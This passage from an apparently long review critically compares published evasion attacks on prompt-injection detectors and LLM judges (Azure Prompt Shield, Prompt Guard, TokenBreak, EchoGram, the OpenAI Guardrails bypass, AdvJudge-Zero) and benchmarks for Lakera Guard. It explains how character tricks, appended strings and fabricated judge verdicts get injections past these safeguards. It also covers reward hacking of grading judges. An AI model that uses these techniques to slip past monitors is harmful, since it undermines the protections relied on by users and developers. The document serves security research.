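Some prompts would evade a detector without being altered, so an evasion rate doesn't show how much the alteration contributed. In an appendix, Hackett and colleagues report what percentage of the unaltered injections each detector caught. Prompt Guard caught 99.85%, while Azure Prompt Shield caught 58.92% and so missed about 41%.

The table subtracts these initial misses from the rates after the attacks.

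| Detector and attack on injection prompts | Evasion rate after the attack | Missed before any change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield, one word-substitution method | 65.34% | 41.08% | About 24 points |
| Azure Prompt Shield, same method with Protect AI v2's word ranking | 73.11% | 41.08% | About 32 points |
| Prompt Guard, average of the character techniques | 70.44% | 0.15% | About 70 points |
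| Prompt Guard, average of the word-substitution methods | 2.76% | 0.15% | About 3 points |

Azure's headline evasion rate of 73.11% was slightly worse than Prompt Guard's 70.44%, but the order reverses after the correction. The character techniques evaded Prompt Guard on about 70% of the injections it had previously caught, while the word substitutions evaded Azure on roughly 54% of those it had caught, even with the borrowed ranking. Because the attacks differ, this comparison doesn't establish which detector is more robust in general, but it does show that similar evasion rates can have very different causes.

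The borrowed ranking also looks more important after the correction. It raised the method's total success by about 8 points, or an eighth, but it raised the success produced by the attack itself from about 24 points to 32, or by a third.

All these differences are approximate, because the baselines seem to come from a different number of prompts. 58.92% equals 383 out of 650, and 99.85% equals 649 out of 650. No whole number of prompts out of 476 gives either percentage, but the attack results for the word-substitution method fit 476 exactly.

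If the 476 prompts used in the attacks were part of the larger set of 650, we can calculate how far this could distort the comparison. Azure missed 267 of the 650, and up to 174 of those misses could lie outside the 476. It would therefore have missed between 93 (20%) and 267 (56%) of the prompts used in the attacks, and the stronger attack on Azure would have added between 17 and 54 percentage points. Prompt Guard missed only one of the 650, so its result barely changes, and the attack on it would have added more than the attack on Azure anywhere in that range.

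Subtraction also assumes that a prompt that passes in its original form will still pass after the change. It may not, since strange characters can make a detector more likely to flag it. An exact correction would compare the two verdicts on each prompt and count only the prompts whose verdict changed from attack to benign.

Even without character injection, Azure missed two in five injections, which is a problem for developers in its own right. Some of those misses may have occurred because the dataset's labels may differ from Microsoft's definition of an injection. Microsoft may also have accepted more misses to keep false positives low. Prompt Guard's near-perfect baseline detection rate doesn't make it the better product, because its first version readily flagged harmless text.

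### Whether the altered prompts still work as attacks

Hackett and colleagues claim in their abstract that their methods evade detection "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the altered prompts should still work against the protected model. They also acknowledge that this effect needs more rigorous measurement. The evasion rates measure how many prompts reached GPT-4o-mini, so they can't provide a firm estimate of how many controlled it.

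The likely loss of effectiveness differs by method. A model can usually read a sentence with accents over its letters. It can act on text hidden in an emoji only if it receives the invisible characters intact, decodes them and treats the result as an instruction. Word-substitution methods are meant to preserve meaning, but a synonym can turn a blunt command into an odd remark that a model is less likely to obey. Other researchers have since tested whether models obey altered text.

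### Mindgard's first report on Azure

The study grew out of work that began with Microsoft's filters. On 20 February 2024, Mindgard noticed that inserting spaces and special characters could change how these filters classified text. At the time, Microsoft offered a preview feature called jailbreak risk detection, introduced in November 2023 (Microsoft, *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*). On 28 March 2024, Microsoft renamed it Prompt Shields and extended it to indirect injections (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

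In *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, Mindgard tested Prompt Shield and AI Text Moderation, two parts of the Azure AI Content Safety service. AI Text Moderation looks for harmful content such as hate speech. Mindgard placed both in front of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and used five character techniques and seven word-based methods. It tested Prompt Shield on jailbreaks and gave no separate result for injections.

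| Filter | Result on unmodified text | Change in detection with character techniques | Change in detection with word-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Text Moderation | 90% accuracy | Fell by 83.05% to 100% | Fell by up to 58.49% |
| Prompt Shield | 89.03% accuracy | Fell by 78.24% to 100% with four techniques; rose by 12.32% with zero-width characters | Fell by 5.13% to 12.82% |

The changes must be proportions of the original detection rate, because a rate of 89.03% can't fall by 100 percentage points or rise by 12.32. A proportional rise of 12.32% takes it almost exactly to 100%, so zero-width characters apparently led Prompt Shield to flag every jailbreak. The most effective word-based method reduced detection to about 78%. CSO's *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety* gives a combined figure for accents, lookalikes, digits and spaces, which cut detection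 of jailbreaks from 89% to 7%. Both accounts sometimes call Prompt Shield "Prompt Guard", which is the name of Meta's product.

The word-based methods did little against Azure in 2024, but one of them reached 65.34% in the later study. The first test used jailbreaks, most of which Azure caught in their original form, while the later figure comes from injections, many of which it missed even without changes. The higher figure therefore isn't evidence that Prompt Shield got worse.

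AI Text Moderation's 90% accuracy is barely above the 89.1% that a filter would score by flagging nothing, since only 109 of the 1,000 test posts were hate speech. AI Text Moderation does not screen for prompt injections, but its result shows why accuracy on an unbalanced test set is a poor measure of detection.

### Disclosure and Microsoft's reply

Mindgard reported the text moderation problem to Microsoft on 4 March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later. Mindgard submitted a separate report on Prompt Shield on 6 June. By 18 June Microsoft had rated the issue as moderate in severity and said it was working on fixes for upcoming updates. Mindgard made the text moderation problem public that day and published a short notice, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), on 24 June.

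Microsoft made Prompt Shields generally available in August 2024. When Mindgard published its full results in October, it said Microsoft had already deployed stronger mitigations. Microsoft did not list such a change in the service's release notes up to that month, so customers could not tell from them when the detector had changed or which techniques it now resisted.

In a statement to CSO, Microsoft thanked Mindgard and confirmed that it had strengthened its filters. It played down the risk, arguing that the behaviour affected a small number of prompts and would not arise in intended use of the service, and that the techniques were confined to the user's own session and did not endanger other users. It added that its systems had other protections besides Prompt Shields.

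Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive and a co-author of the 2025 study, replied that Microsoft's Security Response Center had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. In his view, a repeatable bypass of the filter meant that the service did not work as Microsoft described, even if the bypass affected only a small set of prompts.

Microsoft's point about sessions is reasonable for the jailbreaks that Mindgard tested, because a user who disguises a jailbreak mostly affects their own answers. It is much weaker for indirect injection, where the session belongs to the victim. Microsoft had advertised Prompt Shields as a defense against indirect injection since March 2024.

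The claim about a small number of prompts is also hard to reconcile with the results. Mindgard applied fixed character changes to its whole set of jailbreaks, and detection collapsed under four of the five changes. Microsoft may have meant that few customers would send such text, which is true of ordinary use but does not apply to an attacker.

Mindgard later tested other vendors' products and completed the last disclosures in April 2025. Mindgard says that Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the issues and that all the vendors agreed to publication. Emoji smuggling still evaded Prompt Shield completely, so the 2024 fixes evidently did not stop every attack. Mindgard's first report had not included that technique, so the result does not show whether Microsoft had fixed the original weaknesses.

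### Later changes to Prompt Shields

The October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation already listed "Encoding Attacks" among the classes that the detector recognizes, defining them as attempts to get around a system's rules with character transformations, ciphers and similar devices. The character techniques in the 2025 study are close to this description, and at least one of them worked every time. Listing a class of attack therefore doesn't guarantee a particular detection rate, and Microsoft gave none.

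By May 2026 Microsoft had added a warning to the page that Prompt Shields may miss some attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and had told developers to always add further layers of validation. In the 2024 version, Microsoft's advice that customers do their own testing covered only languages other than the eight on which it had trained and tested the detector.

The largest documented addition is Spotlighting, which Microsoft announced at its Build conference in 2025. It changes the protected model's prompt, so it can help even when the detector has labelled a document benign. According to the July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering*, the service converts the document to base-64, a standard encoding that uses a restricted set of letters, digits and symbols. It also configures the model to trust the encoded text less than instructions from the user and developer. The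 model should then treat any instruction hidden in the document as data, whatever characters the attacker used.

Microsoft leaves Spotlighting off by default. Its base-64 encoding makes a document longer, which raises the cost of processing it and can push a large document over the input limit. In June 2026 Microsoft still classed the feature as a preview and offered it only through the Chat Completions API. It also warned that a model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer when the user hasn't asked about it.

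## TokenBreak, EchoGram and attacks on LLM judges

Mindgard was one of several security companies that published attacks on detectors in 2025. HiddenLayer published three: TokenBreak in June, a bypass of OpenAI's Guardrails framework in October, and EchoGram in November. Palo Alto Networks published AdvJudge-Zero, an automated attack on LLM judges, in March 2026. HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks sell security products for AI systems, some of which compete with the kinds of defence they attacked, so both companies benefit when customers lose confidence in those defences.

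### How an extra letter hides a word

TokenBreak began when HiddenLayer's researchers put an "f" in front of "instructions" in a well-known injection phrase. The detector they were testing stopped flagging the phrase, although a large language model can usually interpret "finstructions" correctly. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) traces the missed detection to the tokenizer, since the three common kinds of tokenizer split the misspelled word differently.

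Byte pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in its training text. To split a new word, it breaks the word into characters and applies the merges it has learned. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it splits a new word by taking the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start, then repeating this on what remains. With either method, a letter added to the start of a word can form a token with the letters after it and shift every later boundary in the word.

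Unigram, which Prompt Guard 2 uses, chooses the most probable split. The probability of a split into tokens t₁ to tₙ is

P = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) reflects how common token t was in the training text. Every extra token multiplies the result by a number well below one, so a split into a few common tokens usually wins. An added "f" can become a token of its own while the rest of the word stays whole.

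| Tokenizer | Result for "finstructions" | Model families that use it |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | fin, struct, ions | RoBERTa |
| WordPiece | fins, truct, ions | BERT, DistilBERT |
| Unigram | Keeps "instruction" within one token | DeBERTa-v2 and v3, XLM-RoBERTa |

All three tokenizers keep the correctly spelled word as a single token. If a classifier has learned to treat that token as a sign of an attack, misspelling the word removes the sign under BPE and WordPiece but not under Unigram.

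### TokenBreak's success by model family

In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) automated the method. Their program runs the detector on each word separately, tries different letters in front of the suspicious words, and then checks the reassembled prompt. It needs the detector's confidence scores but not its weights. Like Hackett and colleagues' word-substitution attacks, it adapts to the detector, but it leaves every original word in the text.

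The researchers tested nine classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic language. They gave each classifier 1,000 texts and attacked only those it had caught in their original form, so the rates in the last column exclude texts that the classifier missed without the attack.

| Task | Model family | Tokenizer | Original texts caught | Share of those that then evaded detection |
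|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | RoBERTa | BPE | 62.20% | 2.09% |
| Prompt injection | DistilBERT | WordPiece | 58.80% | 11.90% |
| Prompt injection | DeBERTa | Unigram | 35.60% | 0% |
| Spam | RoBERTa | BPE | 98.10% | 4.28% |
| Spam | BERT | WordPiece | 99.20% | 78.93% |
| Spam | XLM-RoBERTa | Unigram | 99.80% | 0% |
| Toxic language | RoBERTa | BPE | 78.40% | 25.26% |
| Toxic language | DistilBERT | WordPiece | 78.50% | 76.05% |
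| Toxic language | DeBERTa | Unigram | 87.70% | 0% |

The attack was much less effective against the injection detectors than against most of the other detectors. It changed the verdict on 13 of the 622 prompts that the RoBERTa detector had caught and 70 of the 588 that the DistilBERT detector had caught. Schulz and colleagues report an average success rate of 55.62% for WordPiece models, but the spam and toxic language detectors account for most of that.

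TokenBreak got no prompts past the DeBERTa detector, but that detector had caught only 356 of the 1,000 injection prompts before the attack. Counting both the prompts missed from the start and those that TokenBreak got through, DeBERTa missed the most, with 644, compared with 482 for DistilBERT and 391 for RoBERTa. Some of these misses may have been correct, because the prompts came from Mosscap, a public game in which players try to attack a chatbot but may also type harmless things. Without false positive rates for the three detectors, it is hard to say which was best.

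### The products that TokenBreak spares

Evans and colleagues report that they could predict from a model's family whether TokenBreak would succeed. Both of Protect AI's detectors and both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard use encoders from the DeBERTa family, so the attack should not work on them. Vijil's detector uses ModernBERT, which is not among the families they tested. Microsoft and Google do not disclose the designs of Prompt Shields and Model Armor, so the finding can't be used to predict whether TokenBreak would work on either.

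A Unigram tokenizer protects against little besides letters added to the front of words. The SpecterOps researcher's attack on Prompt Guard 2, published the same month, targeted Unigram itself. Schulz and colleagues object that this attack often produces text that the protected model cannot fully interpret. Their criticism is fair, though their own evidence on protected models is thin. Hackett and colleagues had also evaded Protect AI v2 every time with text hidden in emojis.

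For developers who can't replace their detector, Schulz and colleagues propose splitting the text with a Unigram tokenizer and then translating the pieces into the detector's own vocabulary. This cut TokenBreak's success rate from 11.90% to 0.17% (a single prompt) on the WordPiece injection detector and from 2.09% to zero on the BPE one. On spam, the WordPiece model still missed 29.74%. The researchers do not report whether the translation caused more false alarms. It may have, because the classifier then receives token sequences unlike those in its training data.

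### Two prompts on a small language model

Schulz and colleagues claim that altered text remains "fully effective" against the model behind the detector. They illustrate this with two prompts on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model from Alibaba. One prompt asked the model to state the text above it in French. The model translated the wording of the request itself, with or without the added letters. The other prompt asked for a password, and the model declined both times.

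The model evidently understood the altered prompts about as well as the originals, but neither attack worked, with or without the alteration. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the model produced no undesirable output or action. HiddenLayer did not measure how many successful injections still worked after being altered.

HiddenLayer identified the nine classifiers only by family and reported no response from their makers. It recommended choosing a model with a Unigram tokenizer and promoted its own product, which can identify a model's family.

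### EchoGram's search for strings that flip a verdict

TokenBreak changes the attack text, which may also confuse the protected model. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) avoids this by leaving the attack unchanged and appending a short, often meaningless string. The right string can change a detector's verdict from malicious to benign.

Such strings exist because of how developers collect training data. They often take harmless examples from general datasets used to train language models, and malicious ones from injection competitions and jailbreak collections. A phrase may be common in one source and rare in the other for reasons unrelated to attacks. For example, if "preheat the oven" appears in 50 of 10,000 harmless examples and in none of the 10,000 attacks, a classifier may learn to treat the phrase as evidence that a text is harmless. An attacker may then be able to lower an injection's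 score by adding the phrase.

Schulz and Yeung describe two ways to find candidates. In the first, which they call dataset distillation, an attacker with limited access to the detector can guess which public datasets its developer used and look for sequences that are much more frequent in the harmless data than in the malicious data. In the second, an attacker with the weights can test each token in the tokenizer's vocabulary on a prompt that the detector only just flags. This avoids guessing about datasets, but it takes too many queries to be practical against a detector available only through a vendor's service.

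The researchers then added each candidate to 100 prompts of varying strength and counted how many verdicts it flipped. They checked the best candidates by hand on other prompts. Where no single string was strong enough, they joined several. A successful string can work on many prompts, so an attacker can search once and reuse the result, whereas TokenBreak has to alter each prompt separately.

### What HiddenLayer demonstrated with EchoGram

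In the first example, an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier flagged a simple injection but labelled it benign after the researchers added a nonsense string containing the word "coffee". In a second example, one short string from the tokenizer of an unnamed commercial injection detector flipped the detector's verdict on several prompts.

The third target was Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's open LLM judge, which sorts text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Individual tokens flipped some verdicts on the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and a combination of two worked on a wider range of prompts. The same combinations affected the 4-billion-parameter version. Since the larger version was still vulnerable, Schulz and Yeung suggest that the cause is a flaw in the training of both. Qwen3Guard screens for harmful content, so this result is evidence about LLM judges more generally but provides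 little evidence about injection detection.

These are all examples, and the post gives no overall success rate for any detector. The researchers must have had some rates, because their method scores every string on 100 prompts. But those scores would have overstated the attack's strength, because the top-ranked strings did well partly by chance on those particular prompts. A fair estimate would require testing the strings on new prompts.

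The only evidence on a protected model is one example in which an injection with an added string worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. This plausibly happens often, because the model receives the complete original instruction followed by a few characters that it can ignore. None of Schulz and Yeung's examples involves a detector that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses to protect GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, yet they write that EchoGram can turn the mechanisms defending these models against themselves.

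EchoGram can also produce false alarms. When the researchers inserted strings associated with attacks into harmless questions, an open-source injection detector flagged the questions. An attacker could send many such messages to hide a real attack among false alerts, or to persuade a company to raise the detector's threshold or switch it off. The added words can look natural, so staff who review the alerts may not see why the detector flagged them. Most studies of detectors measure false positives only on ordinary text, so they would miss this problem.

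HiddenLayer described its affected classifier as an older version but did not explain what it had changed since. It also reported no reply from Alibaba or the maker of the commercial detector.

### The OpenAI Guardrails bypass

OpenAI released Guardrails on 6 October 2025 as an open-source set of checks that developers can place around a language model. Some checks use ordinary software, for instance to hide personal information, and others use an LLM judge. The jailbreak check looks for manipulation in the user's prompt, such as role-play or disguised text. The prompt injection check looks for tool calls and tool results that do not serve the user's request.

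Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025) published a bypass of both checks in *Same Model, Different Hat*. They used the default settings, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a threshold of 0.7. The judge returns a verdict and a confidence score.

The researchers first submitted a jailbreak that asked for dangerous instructions about a biological agent. The judge classified it as a jailbreak with 95% confidence, and Guardrails blocked it. They then added a fabricated judge report to the prompt, with a false threshold and a confidence score of 0.675. The judge returned that score, which was just below the real threshold, so the prompt went through and the protected model produced the harmful instructions.

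McCauley and Schulz tested this explanation by lowering the real threshold to 0.6, and Guardrails then blocked the same prompt. The judge had therefore still classified the text as a jailbreak, but with the wrong score. Keeping the lower threshold would do little to stop the attack, since an attacker could write a lower score into the fabricated report.

The second demonstration used an indirect injection. The user gave an agent a secret value and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to make a second web request that would send the secret to an outside address. The judge flagged the original page with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a fabricated verdict to the page, the check raised no alert and the agent attempted the request. This attack is closer than the jailbreak to the danger developers worry about, because the attacker controlled only the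 page and the user did nothing unusual.

Among the HiddenLayer attacks, this one has the clearest evidence of harm beyond the detector, because the protected model did what the attacker wanted in both cases. But McCauley and Schulz show only one successful text for each check, and they do not report a success rate or how many versions they tried.

They conclude that LLM judges are "fundamentally flawed" as detectors, reasoning that a judge must be vulnerable to injection if the model it protects is. The demonstrations show only that a single text can fool both models, and that this is more likely when the two are similar. A text that controls one model will not necessarily control the other, and a developer could choose a different or better-trained model as the judge. The risk is still hard to remove, because a judge has to read at least some of the attacker's text.

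Neither HiddenLayer's post nor Hackread's *OpenAI’s Guardrails Can Be Bypassed by Simple Prompt Injection Attack* includes a response from OpenAI. HiddenLayer advised companies to add independent layers of validation, a kind of product it sells.

### AdvJudge-Zero and its 99% success rate

HiddenLayer wrote its fabricated reports by hand. Palo Alto Networks built a program, AdvJudge-Zero, that searches for text that changes a judge's answer. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a March 2026 post from the company's research group, Unit 42, presents it as a tool for bypassing the LLM judges that enforce safety policies. Unit 42 claims a 99% success rate across widely used kinds of model, including models with more than 70 billion parameters.

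The research behind the post, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), studied judges on a different task, marking answers to mathematics and other questions. Each judge received a question, a response and the correct answer, and had to say whether the response was right. Developers use such judges to reward language models for correct answers during training. A model can then learn to produce text that earns the reward without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Li and colleagues state that their work concerns reward hacking and that they did not attempt to bypass safety filters.

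The attack relies on the two raw numbers that the judge calculates for its possible answers:

F = z_No − z_Yes

If z_No is 4 and z_Yes is 1, F is 3 and the judge answers "No". A string that raises z_Yes to 5 makes F equal to −1, and the judge answers "Yes". To find such strings, the program uses the judge's own model to identify tokens that are likely to begin a response, extends the most likely ones into strings of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change the verdict. These strings include list markers, formatting symbols and stock phrases such as the opening of a worked solution. They look much more natural than the gibberish that gradient-based attacks like GCG tend to produce, so a filter for strange text would probably miss them.

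The tool's search needs the probabilities of possible next tokens and the scores for "Yes" and "No". Someone sending text to a commercial detector would often see neither, although Unit 42 says that the tool interacts with a model "strictly as a user would".

### How the researchers counted successes

Li and colleagues counted a question as a success if at least one string from a large collection changed the verdict, which helped raise the success rate well above what an attacker could expect against a detector. On one set of mathematics problems, the best single string fooled Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 32.7% of questions. The ten best strings together reached 61.5%, and the full collection of 936 reached 99.85%. Across all the general-purpose judges, the median for a single string was 30.3%. An attacker could approach 99.85% only by trying hundreds of strings on each question and learning which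 one had worked.

Second, in the main experiment the string replaced the whole response. The judge was supposed to reject it because it contained no correct answer. An attacker who replaced the whole input to an injection detector would also remove the injection they were trying to get past it.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which they kept a wrong answer and added the string after it. The table shows, for both tests, the share of wrong answers that at least one string got the judge to approve. Li and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but it corresponds to a detector's evasion rate.

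| Judge | String replaces the response (range over four datasets) | String follows a wrong answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 49.47–99.79% | 58.08% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.34–100% | 27.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.25–100% | 8.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.45–99.96% | 3.50% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 2.25–10.77% | 0% |
| Master-RM | 2.25–9.63% | 0% |

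The researchers tried fewer strings on the general-purpose judges in the second test, which accounts for some of the drop. Even so, the rates of 3.5% to 27.5% for those judges are far below 99%. Without any added string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers.

The results for specialized judges also fit poorly with Unit 42's account, which lists models built as "security guards" for other AI systems among those its tool bypassed 99% of the time. The study's four specialized judges all graded answers, and only Omni-Judge came anywhere near that rate. General-Verifier stayed below 4% on every dataset. But when the researchers wrote ten texts by hand that imitated the fields of its prompt, much as HiddenLayer had imitated a judge's report, it approved 32% of wrong answers on one dataset and 1% on another.

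Infosecurity Magazine repeated the 99% figure and added that the attack could let a tool generate harmful content or carry out cyber-attacks. Li and colleagues tested neither outcome, and the judges in their study were not protecting another model. Their closest experiment trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever Qwen3-30B approved its answer. In five of ten training runs on one dataset, the model eventually collected many rewards for wrong answers. Most of the wrongly approved outputs in these experiments were empty.

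Unit 42 did not name any affected product, and neither its post nor Infosecurity Magazine's report includes a response from any model developer. Palo Alto Networks used the post to promote its own tools for managing AI security.

### Adversarial training and new attacks on the retrained judges

Unit 42 recommends adversarial training, which means finding attacks that work and training the model on them with the correct labels. Unit 42 says this can cut the attack success rate from about 99% to "near zero", but does not say whether anyone searched for new attacks after the retraining.

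In an earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues, retraining Omni-Judge reduced the rate at which it approved wrong answers from 96–99% to 2–6% on the three mathematics datasets. The test used new questions, but its attack strings came from the same collection as those in the training examples, so the result mainly shows that the judge had learned to reject familiar strings.

The latest version, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, includes a direct test of this. Straightforward retraining of Omni-Judge reduced the success rate of familiar strings from 99.1% to zero. On a separate set of strings, found with other model families, the judge approved 30.4% of wrong answers before retraining and 32.25% after, so retraining gave no protection against unfamiliar strings.

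The researchers then sorted the strings into nine classes by how they seemed to work and drew training examples evenly from each, so that the most common kind did not dominate. This second training recipe worked better, and the rate on the separate collection fell to 10%. The variety of the attacks in the training data mattered more than their number, which is relevant to any vendor that retrains a detector on attacks that customers or researchers have reported.

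Li and colleagues then repeated the search from a different random starting point and found 3,954 strings that the first search had not. All of these tests replaced the whole response, as in the main experiment.

| Retrained judge | Separate collection of strings | Strings from the new search |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, straightforward recipe | 32.25% | 31.00% |
| Omni-Judge, balanced recipe | 10.00% | 12.25% |
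| Qwen2.5-RLVR, straightforward recipe | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B, straightforward recipe | 0.42% | 10.25% |

The retrained judges failed against new attacks at rates closer to one in ten than to zero, although the two Qwen judges had looked almost perfectly protected until the second search. Retraining was still worthwhile, particularly for Qwen3-30B, which had previously approved nearly every wrong answer. It did not make the judges reject correct answers. In the training experiment, none of the ten runs with the retrained Qwen3-30B went wrong in the way that five runs with the original had.

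The second search still tested the judges less severely than a determined attacker would. The researchers used a program to find strings that fooled two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, then tried those strings on the retrained judges. An adaptive attacker would search against the retrained judge itself and keep whatever worked. The same caution applies to Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained partly on attacks against earlier versions, and to Microsoft's strengthened filters. Unless a vendor develops new attacks against the updated version, a better score on the old attacks may reflect only the detector's training on them.

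## Lakera Guard: company data and independent tests

Lakera Guard is a commercial detector from the Zurich security company Lakera. Most of the public evidence about it comes from tests on fixed collections of attacks. The retrained judges passed this kind of test shortly before failing against new strings. No independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on Lakera Guard with a stated method and success rates, and no public report of a bypass seems to exist.

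Lakera runs the detector on its own servers and does not release the weights. *ChatInject* (2025), a study of indirect injection that used Lakera Guard as one of its defences, describes it as a combination of proprietary models and rules. Lakera trained the models on attacks from real-world red-teaming and from Gandalf, its online hacking game. According to the Mozilla.ai documentation page *Lakera Guard*, an application sends a message or a whole conversation, and the response shows whether Lakera Guard flagged it. The application can also request a breakdown by detector, which an attacker with an account could use to find out which check to work around.

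### Detection and false alarms on public datasets

The most detailed independent results come from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). The paper introduced their own detector, later renamed PIGuard, so they had a reason to look for faults in existing ones. They do not state which version of Lakera Guard they tested or when, but the paper first appeared in October 2024.

Li and Liu took attacks from PINT, Lakera's benchmark, and BIPIA, a public collection of indirect injections. They took harmless texts from PINT, the moderation dataset WildGuard, and NotInject, their own set of 339 harmless sentences built around words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The table shows their accuracy figures converted to detection and false positive rates.

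| Detector | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | PINT false positives | WildGuard false positives | NotInject false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 96.38% | 12.00% | 0.82% | 17.40% | 12.39% |
| Protect AI v2 | 88.53% | 8.67% | 2.78% | 24.82% | 43.36% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 94.19% | 100% | 53.06% | 93.31% | 99.12% |
| GPT-4o as an LLM judge | 92.19% | 66.00% | 2.69% | 15.76% | 13.27% |
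| InjecGuard | 86.43% | 68.34% | 4.64% | 23.89% | 12.68% |

Lakera Guard missed 88% of the BIPIA attacks, although nobody had altered them to evade it. The contrast with its PINT result is more likely due to the definition of an attack than to Lakera's familiarity with its own benchmark, since Protect AI v2 lacked that familiarity and did almost as badly on BIPIA. A planted request that does not override any instructions may fall outside the definition. Prompt Guard's broad injection label covered such text, which would explain why it caught every BIPIA attack and also flagged nearly every sentence in NotInject.

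GPT-4o avoided the trade-off, catching 66% of the BIPIA attacks with false positive rates close to Lakera Guard's on WildGuard and NotInject, but it took about eight seconds per check, compared with 0.7 seconds for Lakera Guard. InjecGuard did slightly better on BIPIA, but Li and Liu had trained it on another part of the same dataset.

In their summary, Li and Liu give Lakera Guard a single "malicious accuracy" of 53.19%, meant to be the average of its PINT and BIPIA results. Those results average 54.19%, so the published figure seems to be one point too low. The separate rates are more useful to a developer because neither is close to the average.

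### Scores collected by a competitor

In *Gate AI* (2026), Goehausen and Sousa compare their own detector with Lakera Guard, using published scores instead of running Lakera Guard themselves. The scores come from Li and Liu, Palit et al. (May 2025), the makers of the rival detector GenTel-Shield (September 2024), and Chitan (March 2026), who was also presenting a competing system.

Most of these scores are F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct:

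F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless texts flagged and FN the number of attacks missed.

| Source of the score | Dataset | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of GenTel-Shield | Goal hijacking | 69.3% | Not given |
| Makers of GenTel-Shield | Jailbreaks | 86.8% | Not given |
| Makers of GenTel-Shield | Prompt leaking | 96.2% | Not given |
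| Palit et al. | deepset's injection dataset | 82.3% | 0.7% |
| Chitan | ILION-Bench | 80.9% | 29.5% |

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, a detector could score 69.3% either by catching 53% of the attacks with no false alarms or by catching every attack and flagging 89% of the harmless texts. The deepset result is more informative because Lakera Guard raised so few false alarms that nearly every flag must have been correct. Its F1 score therefore implies that it caught about 70% of the attacks.

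The false positive rates in the two tables run from under 1% to almost 30%. Lakera has advertised a rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, and Techzine reported in 2025 that the company claimed less than 0.5%. Goehausen and Sousa trace the 0.1% to 0.2% figure to an internal Lakera benchmark that used a calibration the company tunes for each customer. Such tuning could reduce false alarms in real use, but developers should not expect the advertised rate before tuning. NotInject, however, consists entirely of sentences chosen to cause false alarms, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer.

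Goehausen and Sousa report that their own detector beats Lakera Guard when both have the same false positive rate. The comparison favours their detector because they trained it on other parts of the same datasets and chose the matching thresholds on the test examples, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the results. They leave for future work any tests against an attacker who queries the detector.

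### Lakera Guard as a monitor of agents' actions

The datasets above measure only what the detector flagged, not whether the attacks would have controlled a protected model. *SafeMCP* (2026) used Lakera Guard with working agents, but to check the agents' actions instead of incoming text. At every step, the detector received the record of the agent's work so far and judged whether the current action was safe. Results from that set-up would be weak evidence of how well the detector screens incoming email.

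### PINT and its private data

Lakera created the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) because it thought scores on public benchmarks no longer meant much. In its announcement of the webinar *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, the company argues that developers have fitted their detectors too closely to these benchmarks. A detector can reach 99% accuracy on a public dataset and still protect poorly in practice. PINT includes a way to issue new versions of its data if developers fit their detectors too closely to it as well.

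According to *Lakera's Prompt Injection Test (PINT)*, a summary on the aggregator site Plushcap, the benchmark has 3,007 inputs, all in English. Lakera divides them into six categories: injections from public datasets, injections from its own proprietary database, jailbreaks, chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives", which are harmless texts that resemble attacks. Anyone can run the published scoring code on their own dataset, but Lakera chose the contents of the official one and decides when to replace them.

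Lakera states that no model, including its own, is "directly trained" on the PINT data. That does not rule out Lakera having trained its detector on other attacks from the same database, which would resemble the test more closely than any data its competitors had. Such training could explain part of Lakera Guard's roughly eight-point lead over Protect AI v2 on the PINT attacks.

Keeping test data private is a reasonable way to stop competitors from training on it, but outsiders must then trust the company's labels and its choice of attacks. PINT is also static and covers only one language, while Lakera advertises support for more than 100.

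### Gandalf and players who adapt

Lakera's game Gandalf provides better evidence about adaptive attackers, though not about Lakera Guard. Players try to extract a password from a language model's system prompt, and each level adds a different defence. They see how the model responds and revise their prompts, and entering the correct password proves that an attack worked. More than a million people had played the game by the time Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Lakera, described it in *Gandalf the Red*.

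For the study, they ran a randomized version from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The game assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summarizer or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. After two easy levels, players met three defences in random order:

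- a check for particular strings, such as "password", in the player's message or the model's reply
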